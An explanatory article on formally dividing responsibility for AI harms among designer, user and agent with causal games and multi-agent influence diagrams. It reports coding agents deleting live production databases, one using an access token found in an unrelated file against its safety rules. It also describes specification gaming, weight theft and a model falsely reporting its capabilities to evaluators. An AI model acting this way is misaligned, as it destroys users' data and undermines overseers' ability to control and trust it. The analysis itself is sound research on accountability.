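# Attributing responsibility among designer, user and AI agent with multi-agent causal games

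## Three possible sources of a harm, and the causal tools for separating them

When an AI system does harm, the source may be its designer, its user or the system itself. Responsibility attribution means finding out which of them was responsible, and to what degree. One formal approach models the three as players in a single game, in which the designer sets the system's objective, the user gives it instructions, and the AI agent acts. An analyst changes one party's choice in the model, works out what would have happened instead, and uses the results to compute how far each party caused the harm, intended it and deserves blame for it. The approach combines causal modelling with game theory.

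The problem has grown as AI systems have become more autonomous. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argued that greater autonomy increases the potential for both misuse and accidents, and that accidents can happen because someone misspecified an instruction or the system misinterpreted it. The damage can look the same in either case, but whoever wrote the instruction is at fault in the first and the system is at fault in the second.

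A case from April 2026 shows the difficulty. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. By the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it then found an access token (a digital key that lets one program command another) in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data at the company's cloud provider, Railway.

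The founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative", and also blamed Railway for allowing a deletion without a confirmation step. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, spoke of a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions, though he acknowledged that the agent had reached an old part of Railway's interface that lacked the usual delay on deletions. Railway later restored the data. The two men largely agree about what happened but disagree about whose doing it was. Even describing the token as "granted" rather than "found" shifts some of the responsibility from one party to another.

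Fortune (2025) reported a similar, earlier case from July 2025, in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes terms that seem well suited to such disputes. In *misuse*, a user intentionally has an AI system cause harm against the developer's intent. In *misalignment*, the AI system itself knowingly causes such harm. In a *mistake*, a short sequence of the system's outputs directly causes harm, but the system did not know that it would. The paper adds a fourth area, *structural risks*, for harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems and that no change to a single one of them would have prevented.

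Shah and colleagues give "knowingly" an unusually wide meaning. Behaviour counts as misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, which means that the factor is present in the system or in its training process. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. Their example is an assistant that makes a joke about death to a user who, unknown to the assistant, is at a funeral. The joke would normally be funny, and the harm comes from a fact that nobody gave the system, so this counts as a mistake rather than misalignment.

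Applied to PocketOS, the test rules out misuse, because nobody asked for the deletion. If the agent had no way of knowing that the volume held live data, the reason was extrinsic and the deletion was a mistake. But Crane said that he had configured the tool with explicit safety rules. A tendency to guess where the rules require checking is a fact about the system, so it is an intrinsic reason and makes the deletion a case of misalignment. Both descriptions seem right, and the agent's own account does not help to choose between them. Asked to explain itself, it wrote "I guessed instead of verifying". An apology that an angry user has asked for is poor evidence of why the system acted, because, as Live Science pointed out, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and they can be sycophantic.

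A more serious problem with using these definitions to attribute responsibility is that misalignment, as Shah and colleagues define it, covers two of the three sources one would most like to separate. It can come from *specification gaming*, where the designer's reward or training data gives the system an incentive to do something the designer did not want, or from *goal misgeneralisation*, where the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but goes wrong in new situations. Specification gaming suggests a fault in the designer's work, while an unintended goal seems to belong more to the agent. In one of their scenarios, a system is rewarded for the number of its code changes that go live, and learns to pursue that number at the expense of good code. They list both an incorrect training input and flawed cognition as possible reasons, and warn that these categories may not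 be clearly separable.

They designed the scheme to group risks by which safeguards would help, not to assign blame, and they state that the areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. A misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) falls under both misuse and misalignment. This overlap is no great problem for choosing safeguards, since one can adopt both sets, but it leaves open how to divide responsibility. When the designer's training, the user's stray token and the agent's guess all contributed, a label doesn't show whether the data would have survived with a narrower token or a differently trained agent. Working out what would have happened takes a model of how the parts depend on one another.

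### Causing, intending, deserving blame and being liable

People also misunderstand each other because "responsible" can mean at least four things. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) treats three of them, causation, intention and blameworthiness, as separate ingredients of moral responsibility.

Whether someone caused a harm depends on how their action affected the outcome, while whether they intended it depends on why they acted. Roughly, on Halpern's definition, a person intends an outcome of their action if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. In the trolley problem, a well-known puzzle in moral philosophy, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one man. The bystander causes his death but does not intend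 it by this definition, because they would have pulled the lever just as readily had the track been empty. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the man's body stops the trolley. The bystander again causes one death, but this time the plan works only if the trolley hits him, and people typically judge diverting it less permissible. By the same test, the PocketOS agent probably did not intend the loss of the live data, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that it chose deletion because the data would be lost.

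Blameworthiness also depends on what the person believed and how great a burden the alternative would have been. Halpern imagines that Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. If Bob does nothing and Tom dies, Bob's choice determined the outcome, yet few would blame him. People also don't usually blame someone who reasonably believed that their action could not affect the outcome. Halpern defines a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1, which depends on how much the action raised the probability of the harm and on the burden of acting otherwise. Whoever left the token where the agent could find it helped to cause the deletion, but how much blame they deserve depends on what they knew about the token's powers and how much trouble a narrower one would have been. Crane's comment to ABC News, "I thought we were protected", is a claim about what Crane believed.

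Legal liability is separate from the other three and can differ from all of them. Legislatures shape it for purposes such as compensating victims and encouraging care. Under the European Union's product liability directive (2024), a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not intent or carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the company's liability to the victim, although the victim's own fault may. Two liable companies can each owe the whole sum, so a designer with a small share of the blame may have to pay all the compensation. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), this strict regime now extends to software developers and AI providers, for products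 that enter the EU market after 9 December 2026.

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This rule took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*, 2025). Air Canada had tried a similar argument in a Canadian tribunal, calling its chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and lost (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). Business groups worried that the Californian bill would also shut out evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, but the enacted text expressly lets defendants present such evidence (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). So a causal analysis may well matter in court, but a defendant cannot use the AI agent's share in causing the harm to escape liability. Causal games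 offer measures of causation, intention and blameworthiness, but not of liability.

### Structural causal models

All three measures depend on statements about what would have happened otherwise, and a structural causal model gives such statements an exact meaning. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in using a model with two sorts of variable. Noise variables represent everything outside the model and are its only source of randomness. Each remaining variable is determined by its causes and its own noise variable through a fixed rule, called its *structural equation*. Hammond and colleagues also assume that the noise variables are independent of one another.

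An invented example has two variables. D is 1 if an AI agent sends a delete command, and L is 1 if the company loses its data; each is 0 otherwise. The equation for D is D = N, where the noise N is 1 if the agent runs into the kind of fault that provokes a deletion, which happens with probability 0.1. L depends on D and a second noise variable, the hidden state of the storage. The table gives two versions of this second noise variable, model A and model B.

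| Hidden state of the storage | Probability in model A | Probability in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Data safe whatever the agent does | 0.70 | 0.665 |
| Data lost only if the agent deletes | 0.25 | 0.285 |
| Data lost whatever the agent does | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Data lost only if the agent does not delete | 0 | 0.035 |

The last row may look odd, but a deletion could, for instance, stop a corrupted file from spreading.

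An *intervention*, written do(D = 1), discards the equation for D, sets D to 1 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In model A, the probability of loss is then 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Under do(D = 0) it is 0.05, so deletion raises the risk by 0.25. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Someone who learns that the data are gone should raise their probability that the agent sent the command from 0.1 to 0.4, because deletion is a likely explanation. Someone who smashes the disks with a hammer also sets L to 1, but their probability should stay at 0.1, because intervening on an effect does not change its causes.

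A *counterfactual* concerns a particular case that has already happened. Suppose the agent sent the command and the company lost its data. Would the data have survived if the agent had not sent it? Calculating the answer takes three steps.

1. Update on the evidence. The data were lost after a deletion, so in model A the storage was in one of two states, "lost only if the agent deletes" or "lost whatever the agent does". Their probabilities were 0.25 and 0.05, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 5/6 and 1/6.
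2. Change the variable. Set D to 0 and keep the updated noise.
3. Recompute. The data are still lost only in the state "lost whatever the agent does", so the probability of loss is 1/6, or about 0.17.

The answer is higher than the 0.05 obtained under do(D = 0), because the loss is evidence that the storage may have been going to fail anyway. An investigator who ignores that evidence will overstate the effect of the deletion.

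In model B, the probability of loss is 0.285 + 0.015 = 0.30 with a deletion and 0.015 + 0.035 = 0.05 without one, just as in model A, so no experiment on D and L, however large, could tell the two models apart. But their equations differ, and the counterfactual probability of loss is 0.015/0.30 = 0.05 in model B, compared with 0.17 in model A. Hammond and colleagues, like Pearl, put counterfactuals on a level above interventions because counterfactuals require knowledge of the underlying mechanism, which here means knowing how the storage fails. The calculation above also assumes that the noise terms are independent. If one faulty server both provokes the agent and endangers the data, the calculation is wrong until the analyst adds the server to the model.

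### Utility, best response and Nash equilibrium

In the example, a random fault determines what the agent does. Designers, users and capable AI agents instead choose their actions by considering the likely results and what the others might do, and game theory describes such choices. A player's *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, players compare options by expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by probability. An AI agent's utility function is a hypothesis about how the system behaves and doesn't imply that it feels anything.

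A *policy* is a player's rule for choosing an action given what the player observes. It is a *best response* if no other policy would give the player a higher expected utility while the other players' policies stay fixed. A player's best response therefore depends on the other players' policies.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing their policy alone. A game can have more than one, as Hammond and colleagues' job market example shows. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to hire the worker, based on whether they have a degree but without information about their temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy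 one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. In one Nash equilibrium, the system hires only graduates and all workers get a degree, because the job is worth more to them than university costs. The firm does best to hire them, since hiring brings it 0.5 on average and rejecting brings −0.5. In another, the system hires everybody and nobody gets a degree, because it would cost money without improving their chances of being hired. The firm's average payoffs from hiring and rejecting are the same as before, so it still does best to hire.

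Hammond and colleagues combine causal models and games in structural causal games, which are structural causal models where some variables are players' decisions and others are their utilities. In the job market example, this lets us work out what happens if one worker is made to skip university while the hiring rule stays the same. The worker gets no job if the system hires only graduates, but gets one if it hires everybody.

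## Drawing the three parties as players in one game

Structural causal games build on the *multi-agent influence diagram* (MAID), which the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced in 2001 as a compact way to write down and solve games. A MAID consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Chance variables (usually drawn as circles) represent what no player controls, decision variables (squares) represent the players' choices, and utility variables (diamonds) represent their payoffs. Each decision and each utility variable belongs to one player. No arrow leaves a utility variable because, as *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) explains, it is a component of a player's payoff and not part of the state of the game.

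An arrow's meaning depends on where it ends. An arrow into a chance or utility variable means the variable's probabilities depend on the variable the arrow comes from, and the modeller supplies a table of these probabilities. An arrow into a decision means the player learns the value of the variable it comes from before choosing. If the arrow is missing, the player chooses without seeing that value. In the job market example, an arrow runs from the worker's degree to the hiring decision, but none runs from the worker's temperament.

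The modeller writes no table for the decisions, because the players' policies fill that gap. Once every player has a policy π, the probability of any complete course of events is a product of two parts:

∏ P(value | values of its parents) × ∏ π(choice | what the player sees)

The left-hand product is over the chance and utility variables, and the right-hand product is over the decisions. A variable's "parents" are the variables with arrows into it. A player's expected utility is the expected sum of its utility variables.

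### The deployment example

The deployment example is an invented case in which each party makes one decision. The designer chooses to train the AI agent on either a *speed-only* objective, which rewards fast work, or a *guarded* one, which also penalises harm. The user tells the AI agent either to skip a safety check or to keep it. The AI agent then takes a shortcut or a careful route. A shortcut leads to harm with probability 0.8 if the user said to skip the check and 0.2 if the user said to keep it. The careful route never leads to harm.

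| Variable | Kind | Values | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Designer's decision | Speed-only or guarded | – |
| Instruction | User's decision | Skip or keep the check | – |
| Route | AI agent's decision | Shortcut or careful | Instruction |
| Harm | Chance | Yes or no | Instruction, route |
| Designer's utility | Utility | 0 for speed-only, −3 for guarded | Objective |
| User's utility | Utility | 0 for skipping, −1 for keeping | Instruction |
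| AI agent's utility | Utility | 10 for the shortcut, 6 for care; minus 30 for harm if the objective is guarded | Objective, route, harm |

In the event, the designer chose speed-only, the user said to skip the check, the AI agent took the shortcut, and harm followed.

The costs of 3 and 1 are all the player's losses from the choice minus all the gains, so no arrow runs from harm to the designer's or the user's utility. In a real case, someone would have to determine these numbers. In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, a guide for practitioners, Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) call this a demanding task that no type of game model avoids.

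The table has no arrow from the objective to the route, so the AI agent observes the instruction but not the designer's choice of objective. The objective determines the AI agent's reward, but a trained system does not normally look up its reward function while it works. The objective instead influences what the agent does through training, which has already fitted the agent's policy to that reward.

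To find the AI agent's best policy under each objective, compare the expected utility of the two routes after each instruction.

| Objective | Instruction | Shortcut | Careful route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-only | Skip | 10 | 6 |
| Speed-only | Keep | 10 | 6 |
| Guarded | Skip | 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −14 | 6 |
| Guarded | Keep | 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 | 6 |

Under speed-only, the AI agent's best policy is always to take the shortcut. Under guarded, it is always to take care, though care beats the shortcut by only 6 to 4 when the user keeps the check. With a smaller penalty of 10, the shortcut would be worth 2 after "skip" and 8 after "keep", so the agent would take care only when the user had switched the check off.

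The designer does better with speed-only (0 against −3) and the user does better by skipping the check (0 against −1), whatever the others do. The three parties' choices therefore form a Nash equilibrium. None of them acted against their own interests, yet any of them could have made the harm less likely or ruled it out.

### From a diagram to a causal model

The arrows in a MAID need not represent causes. A MAID with an arrow from an incident report to the harm could fit the records as well as one with the arrow reversed, but deleting the report would not undo the harm. A MAID therefore supports only predictions from observations. Hammond and colleagues define a *causal game* as a MAID that also gives the right probabilities when someone sets variables from outside, whatever policies the players have. A *structural causal game* is a causal game in which each variable has its own noise variable,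 so fixing the players' policies turns the game into a structural causal model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions.

The next table lists one question of each type about the deployment example, with a speed-only objective and an AI agent that always takes the shortcut. The model in each row can also be used to answer the questions in the rows above it.

| Model | Question | Answer |
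|---|---|---|
| MAID | Harm occurred. How likely is it that the user skipped the check? | 0.8, if users skip it half the time |
| Causal game | How likely is harm if someone forces the user to keep the check? | 0.2 |
| Structural causal game | Harm occurred after the user skipped the check. How likely would it have been with the check kept? | 0.25, on one further assumption |

The further assumption is that keeping the check never causes a harm that skipping it would have avoided. We need it because the probabilities don't determine the noise behind the harm, which was also true in models A and B. Under this assumption, the 20 in 100 shortcuts that end in harm with the check are all among the 80 in 100 that end in harm without it, so the answer is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If none of the 20 were among the 80, the answer would be 0. The assumption is reasonable for most safety checks.

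The 0.2 in the middle row is also based on the assumption that the AI agent keeps its policy when someone overrules the user. The analyst has to decide separately whether the other players adapt to a change, and that decision can alter the attribution a great deal.

Researchers have applied this family of models to several problems in AI safety. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists examples including reward tampering (where an AI system modifies its own reward function) and formal definitions of honesty, deception and manipulation.

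### Is the designer a player?

One could leave the designer out of the game and treat the objective as a fixed feature of the AI agent's utility table. The agent's best policy would be the same. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) treats any party with a fixed policy this way, as a part of the environment that cannot adapt. For predicting what the AI agent will do, this approach is simpler and works just as well.

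Treating the designer's choice as a fixed parameter discards much of the information needed to attribute responsibility. A parameter has no alternatives or costs, so the model no longer shows that the designer could have chosen the guarded objective at a cost of 3. Responsibility for the harm would then seem to lie between the user and the AI agent, simply because of how someone drew the diagram.

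A formal test of agency is also a poor guide to who belongs in a model of blame. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a decision-maker as an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function. They call this agency trivial unless the decision-maker's behaviour changes with something else in the game, because anything can pass for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. By this standard, the AI agent is the only non-trivial agent in the deployment example. Its best policy depends on the designer's, whereas the designer picks speed-only and the user skips the check no matter what. Yet few people would excuse a designer for being so set on speed that nothing could change their mind. Jørgensen and colleagues want to predict behaviour, and they do not claim to capture everything that philosophers mean by agency.

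Even if the designer's utility fell by a further 20 whenever harm occurred, the guarded objective would not be part of any Nash equilibrium. With the user skipping the check, speed-only would bring an expected loss of 0.8 × 20 = 16 from this change, while choosing the guarded objective lowers the designer's utility by only 3. But the Nash test holds the AI agent's policy fixed while the designer considers a switch. If the AI agent will behave the same either way, the designer gains 3 by going back to speed-only.

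This clearly misdescribes a designer who knows how training works. One remedy is to draw an arrow from the objective to the route and require the AI agent to do its best under each objective. The designer then compares 16 with 3 and chooses the guarded objective. The arrow captures the designer's foresight correctly but misdescribes the AI agent, which never reads its objective. The deployment example avoids the problem by giving the designer a fixed net cost.

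### One user or many?

"The user" is often several people. A manager may write the standing configuration while an employee types the request. Jørgensen and colleagues propose that a group counts as one collective agent if we can predict what it does by assuming its joint actions are rational and goal-directed.

They illustrate this with *actor-critic* systems, a common design in machine learning. One component, the actor, chooses actions to get a high score from the other, the critic. The critic's only objective is to predict the reward accurately. Neither component has the reward itself as its objective, but the pair behaves as if it did, so a model with a single reward-seeking player describes it faithfully. The AI agent in the deployment example could be such a pair internally, and drawing it as one player would still be legitimate.

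The same criterion would often justify merging the manager and the employee. If both want to save time and reliably skip the check, a model with one user, whose cost is 1, predicts their behaviour well. But if the system skips the check only when both agree, either one could have kept it, perhaps at very different personal cost, and the merged model can't represent this. An analyst who wants to know which of them to blame needs to model two decisions and two utilities.

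Thousands of unconnected users pose the opposite difficulty, because their instructions don't form a common plan. It then seems best to draw the user whose instruction preceded the harm as a player and treat the other users as background. In both cases, the choice of players affects how much blame each party receives.

### What the common-knowledge assumption hides

MAIDs make the strong assumption that all players know the game, know that the others know it, and so on without end. Hammond and colleagues also assume this, and they acknowledge that relaxing it would add complications, which they leave aside. In the deployment example, the assumption means that the user knows the designer prefers speed-only, expects the AI agent to take the shortcut, and understands that skipping the check raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.8.

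Many real users know none of this. A user might wrongly believe that the designer chose the guarded objective, and so expect the AI agent to take care whether or not the user checks. Skipping the check then appears to save a cost of 1 without adding to the risk, when it actually adds 0.6. The diagram, the choices and the harm are the same as for a user who knew everything, so the model as drawn cannot represent the difference between the two. By his own account, Jeremy Crane of PocketOS was mistaken in this way.

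Game theorists distinguish two sorts of ignorance, as Vonk and colleagues explain. *Imperfect* information is uncertainty about what has happened so far in the game. A missing arrow represents it well, as with the AI agent, which does not see the objective. *Incomplete* information is uncertainty about the structure of the game itself, such as what the other players want or can observe. An ordinary MAID cannot show that a player is wrong about that structure.

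Foxabbott and colleagues give an example in which the AI system is mistaken about which game it is playing. A human tests whether the system reports its capabilities honestly. The human can see the true capability level, and gains 1 by deploying an honest system but loses 5 by deploying a dishonest one. The AI system gains 1 if deployed and loses 1 otherwise, so it would do best to be honest. But it believes it is in a different test, in which the human sees only its report and wants to keep highly capable systems out of use. It therefore always reports low capabilities. When its capabilities are high, the human catches the lie and refuses to deploy it. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the real game or the imagined one, so an analyst who solved either game would fail to predict it.

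Their remedy is to give each player a private MAID and beliefs about which MAIDs the other players have in mind. To solve such a model, the analyst starts from the deepest layer of beliefs, works out the best response there, and moves up one layer at a time. An earlier extension, *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014), also represents players' beliefs and ways of deciding, but according to Foxabbott and colleagues it still requires those beliefs to come from a shared starting point. Private MAIDs are more realistic, but they require evidence of what each party believed, including about the others.

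Hammond and colleagues suggest that the objective view may suit a third party, such as an arbiter or a system designer. That seems right for causation, because once the policies are fixed, the probability of harm with the check kept is 0.2 whatever the user believed. The objective view is much less convincing for blame, since a user who had good reason to expect a careful AI agent deserves less blame than one who knew about the shortcut.

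### Game trees and software

Games with successive moves are traditionally drawn as trees, which branch at every choice and chance event. In the deployment example, the tree branches on the objective, the instruction and the route, and then on whether harm occurs if the AI agent took the shortcut, which makes twelve endings. The AI agent has four decision points in this tree. It cannot see the objective, so the tree has to mark which pairs of points the agent cannot tell apart. Each additional user with a yes-or-no choice would double the number of endings but add only one decision and one utility to the diagram.

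Trees are better than diagrams at showing games whose branches differ in structure. The tree shows directly that harm cannot follow the careful route, whereas the diagram records this only in a probability table. Trees are less suited to causal questions because some variables have no value on some branches and the order of the branches limits which interventions one can express.

The diagram also helps with a gap in the Nash test. In the deployment example the user never says "keep", so the test doesn't constrain what the AI agent would do after that instruction. A policy of taking the shortcut after "skip" and the careful route after "keep" passes, and so does a policy of always taking the shortcut. The difference affects the user's responsibility, because keeping the check would have removed the risk entirely under the first policy but left a risk of 0.2 under the second.

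Game theorists usually exclude such arbitrary policies by requiring best responses in every *subgame*, a part of the game that one can solve separately. The tree has no smaller subgame that contains a decision, because any cut separates points that some player cannot tell apart. In the diagram, one can set the instruction to "keep" and solve the remaining game between the designer and the AI agent. The designer still chooses speed-only, and the AI agent's only best response is the shortcut, so only the policy of always taking the shortcut meets this requirement. Hammond and colleagues show that every subgame of a tree has a counterpart in the matching MAID, which often has additional subgames.

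Extra subgames also save computing time. Hammond and colleagues timed both representations on a family of games in which most players compete in separate pairs. With nine players, finding an equilibrium took about a thousand times longer with the tree.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues reported in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) that there was plenty of software for other representations of games but none for MAIDs. Some of the same researchers have since filled this gap with PyCID, an open-source Python library. The modeller lists the arrows, assigns the decisions and utilities to players, and supplies the probability tables. PyCID then draws the diagram and finds every equilibrium in which no player randomises, which is all the deployment example needs. It handles predictions and interventions but not counterfactuals in games, so the modeller still has to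 calculate figures like the 0.25 above separately.

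## Whether the other parties adapt when one choice is changed

In the deployment example, no arrow runs from the objective to the route, but the designer's choice still affects what the AI agent does because training fits the agent's policy to its reward. An ordinary MAID omits such links between policies, so they can be found only by solving the game, whereas Hammond and colleagues include them in the diagram. These links matter for attribution because the same change to the designer's choice can leave the harm as likely as before or remove it altogether, depending on whether the AI agent's policy adapts.

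### Mechanised games

A *mechanised game* is a causal game with an extra variable for each original one, representing the rule that produces the original's value. The rule is the player's policy for a decision, and the probability table for a chance or utility variable. The deployment example gains seven variables: the three players' policies, the table for harm and the three utility tables.

Arrows into a policy come from whatever the player takes into account when choosing it. Unlike the arrows in the original game, these can form loops. In the job market example, the worker's best policy depends on whom the firm hires and the firm's best policy depends on who goes to university, so arrows run in both directions between the two policies.

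The modeller must also state how the players choose. A *rationality relation* lists, for every setting of the other policies and tables, the policies a player might adopt. These are usually the player's best responses, but the list could instead contain every policy that is good enough, or describe a player who acts at random. It must contain at least one policy, and may contain several because a player can be indifferent between them. A *rational outcome* is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is on its player's list given the others. If every player makes a single decision and chooses best responses, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria.

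Hammond and colleagues prove that, for players who choose best responses, the shape of the diagram is enough to tell which policies can depend on what. Call the policy or table in question M. The analyst removes all arrows between the extra variables and asks two questions about the player:

1. If one already knows what the player saw and did, could learning M still change one's expectations about the player's later payoffs?
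2. Could learning M change one's expectations about what the player sees?

If either answer is yes, an arrow belongs between M and the player's policy. One can answer both questions with *d-separation*, a standard rule that traces paths along the arrows in either direction. Knowing the value of a variable on a path normally blocks the path. But if two arrows on the path both point into a variable, that variable blocks the path unless one knows its value or the value of something it affects.

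The designer's policy affects the objective, which affects the AI agent's payoff, and the AI agent sees nothing that would block this path. So the AI agent's policy can depend on the designer's. Given what the designer chose, though, the designer's utility table makes no difference to the AI agent, because the only path from the table to the AI agent's payoff is blocked at the designer's utility, where two arrows meet.

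| Policy | What it can depend on |
|---|---|
| Designer's | The designer's utility table |
| User's | The user's utility table |
| AI agent's | The AI agent's utility table, the table for harm, the designer's policy, the user's policy |

The AI agent's policy depends on the user's policy only because of the question about what the player sees. An analyst who requires best responses in every subgame can skip that question, which removes the arrow from the user's policy to the agent's.

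### Changes that players know about and changes they don't

A *post-policy intervention* changes a variable after all players have settled on their policies, so nobody adapts to it. The analyst solves the original game and then makes the change. A *pre-policy intervention* changes a policy or a table before the players choose, so they adapt to it. In this case, the analyst makes the change first and then solves the new game. Hammond and colleagues point out that the difference is what the players know when they choose, not the order in which they move.

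A pre-policy intervention can also replace a rationality relation, which changes how a player chooses rather than the situation the player faces. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) lists this as one of four basic types of intervention and proves that every causal intervention on a game can be built from these four.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the job market. In their post-policy example, someone forces the worker to go to university and the firm's hiring system isn't informed. University reduces the worker's utility by 1.5 on average (1 for hard workers and 2 for lazy ones). The worker's expected utility is therefore 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 if the system hires graduates and −1.5 if it rejects them. The system can reject graduates in an equilibrium where nobody goes to university, because the firm then loses nothing by having this policy.

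The pre-policy example is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. The firm knows about the lottery before it chooses a hiring policy. It can no longer infer from a degree how hard someone works, so it does best to hire everybody. The worker always gets the job and pays for university half the time, so the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 17/4.

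The values 7/2 and 17/4 come from different interventions, since one sends everybody to university and the other sends half. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure the effect of the announcement. Isolating the effect of adaptation requires keeping the change the same and varying only whether the firm knows about it, as the table does for hiring systems that don't randomise.

| Change | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
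|---|---|---|
| Everybody goes to university | −3/2 or 7/2 | 7/2 |
| A lottery sends half | 7/4 or 17/4 | 17/4 |

In both rows, the announcement rules out the lower figure, because a firm that knows degrees are uninformative has no reason to reject anyone.

Adaptation can also turn a helpful change into a harmful one. Hammond and colleagues model a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The regulator expected customers to be better off on average. In the model, two insurers charge £206 to new customers and £244 to existing ones. If they simply extended the lower price to everyone, the average customer's gain from buying insurance would rise from £52 to £90. But they know about the ban and reset their prices, one to £288 and the other to £250, and the gain falls to about £23. Hammond and colleagues emphasise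 that the model is highly simplified, but within it, a forecast that ignored the insurers' response would have wrongly predicted that the ban would help customers.

### Did the designer make a difference?

In the deployment example, the three parties' actual choices gave a 0.8 probability of harm. The next table shows what that probability would be if each party's choice were changed.

| Change | Other policies stay fixed | Other players adapt |
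|---|---|---|
| Designer chooses guarded | 0.8 | 0 |
| User keeps the check | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AI agent takes care | 0 | 0 |

Suppose someone switches the objective to guarded after training has fixed the AI agent's policy. The AI agent's expected utility falls from 10 to −14, but it keeps taking the shortcut, so the probability of harm stays at 0.8 and the designer's choice makes no difference. If the designer instead switches the objective before training, the AI agent learns to take care, because its expected utility is then 6 rather than −14. The probability of harm drops from 0.8 to 0, so the designer's choice makes a difference of 0.8.

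The timing of the change doesn't matter when the choice being changed is the user's or the AI agent's. The speed-only AI agent takes the shortcut whatever the user says, and neither the designer nor the user would change policy in response to a more careful AI agent.

For an objective used in training, the pre-policy question seems clearly the right one. The designer chose the objective before the AI agent had a policy, so the real alternative was to train a different agent. In the post-policy question, the alternative is to train the agent for speed and then relabel its reward, which nobody would have considered. Using that question would also clear every designer of responsibility, because the objective affects harm only through the agent's policy. With that policy fixed, the designer's difference is 0 however reckless the objective or terrible the harm.

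The pre-policy question counts the AI agent's response towards the designer's 0.8, but this does not reduce the agent's own figure. The agent would also have lowered the risk by 0.8 by switching to the careful route. The two figures are differences that each party could have made, not shares of a fixed total. Hammond and colleagues suggest that if a change to one player's policy leaves another with no rational response except a harmful one, the first player is at least somewhat to blame. They add that this is less clear when each player's policy depends on the other's.

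A better objection is that the figure of 0.8 assumes perfect training. If training produced an agent that accepted any policy within 2 points of the best, the agent might still take the shortcut a tenth of the time under the guarded objective, because each shortcut after "skip" loses it 20 points. The probability of harm could then be as high as 0.08, and the designer's difference as low as 0.72. If the agent learned some other goal, the difference could be smaller still.

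For changes made after release, the right question depends on whether the system is retrained. Editing the reward function without retraining is a post-policy intervention, and the answer of 0 is correct because a designer who did only this would have prevented no harm. Retraining is a pre-policy intervention on the next version, so it can prevent only later harms.

New standing instructions are a less obvious case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that instructions and examples can change how a deployed language model responds while its parameters stay the same. The policy doesn't change, but it receives a new input. To represent this, the modeller has to add a variable for the standing instructions, with an arrow into the route, and make a post-policy intervention on that variable. An analyst who overlooks this option might conclude that retraining was the designer's only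 option, when a sentence in the instructions might have been enough.

### Why counterfactuals need more assumptions

An investigator usually wants to know what would have happened in a particular case where harm has already occurred. The investigator can still update on the evidence, make the change and recompute, but players' policies raise two problems that don't arise in ordinary structural causal models.

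The first is how to represent randomness in a policy. Suppose the AI agent takes the shortcut half the time, whatever the instruction. It took the shortcut after "skip", harm followed, and we want to know how likely harm would have been if the user had kept the check. If the agent in effect tosses one coin before reading the instruction, it would have taken the shortcut again, and the probability is the 0.25 worked out earlier. If it tosses a separate coin for each instruction, the probability is 0.125. Observing the agent's behaviour can't show which description is right, because both give the same probabilities for everything it actually does. Hammond and colleagues assume separate coins, both for different observations and for different policies, which is a reasonable default when one knows nothing about how a player randomises.

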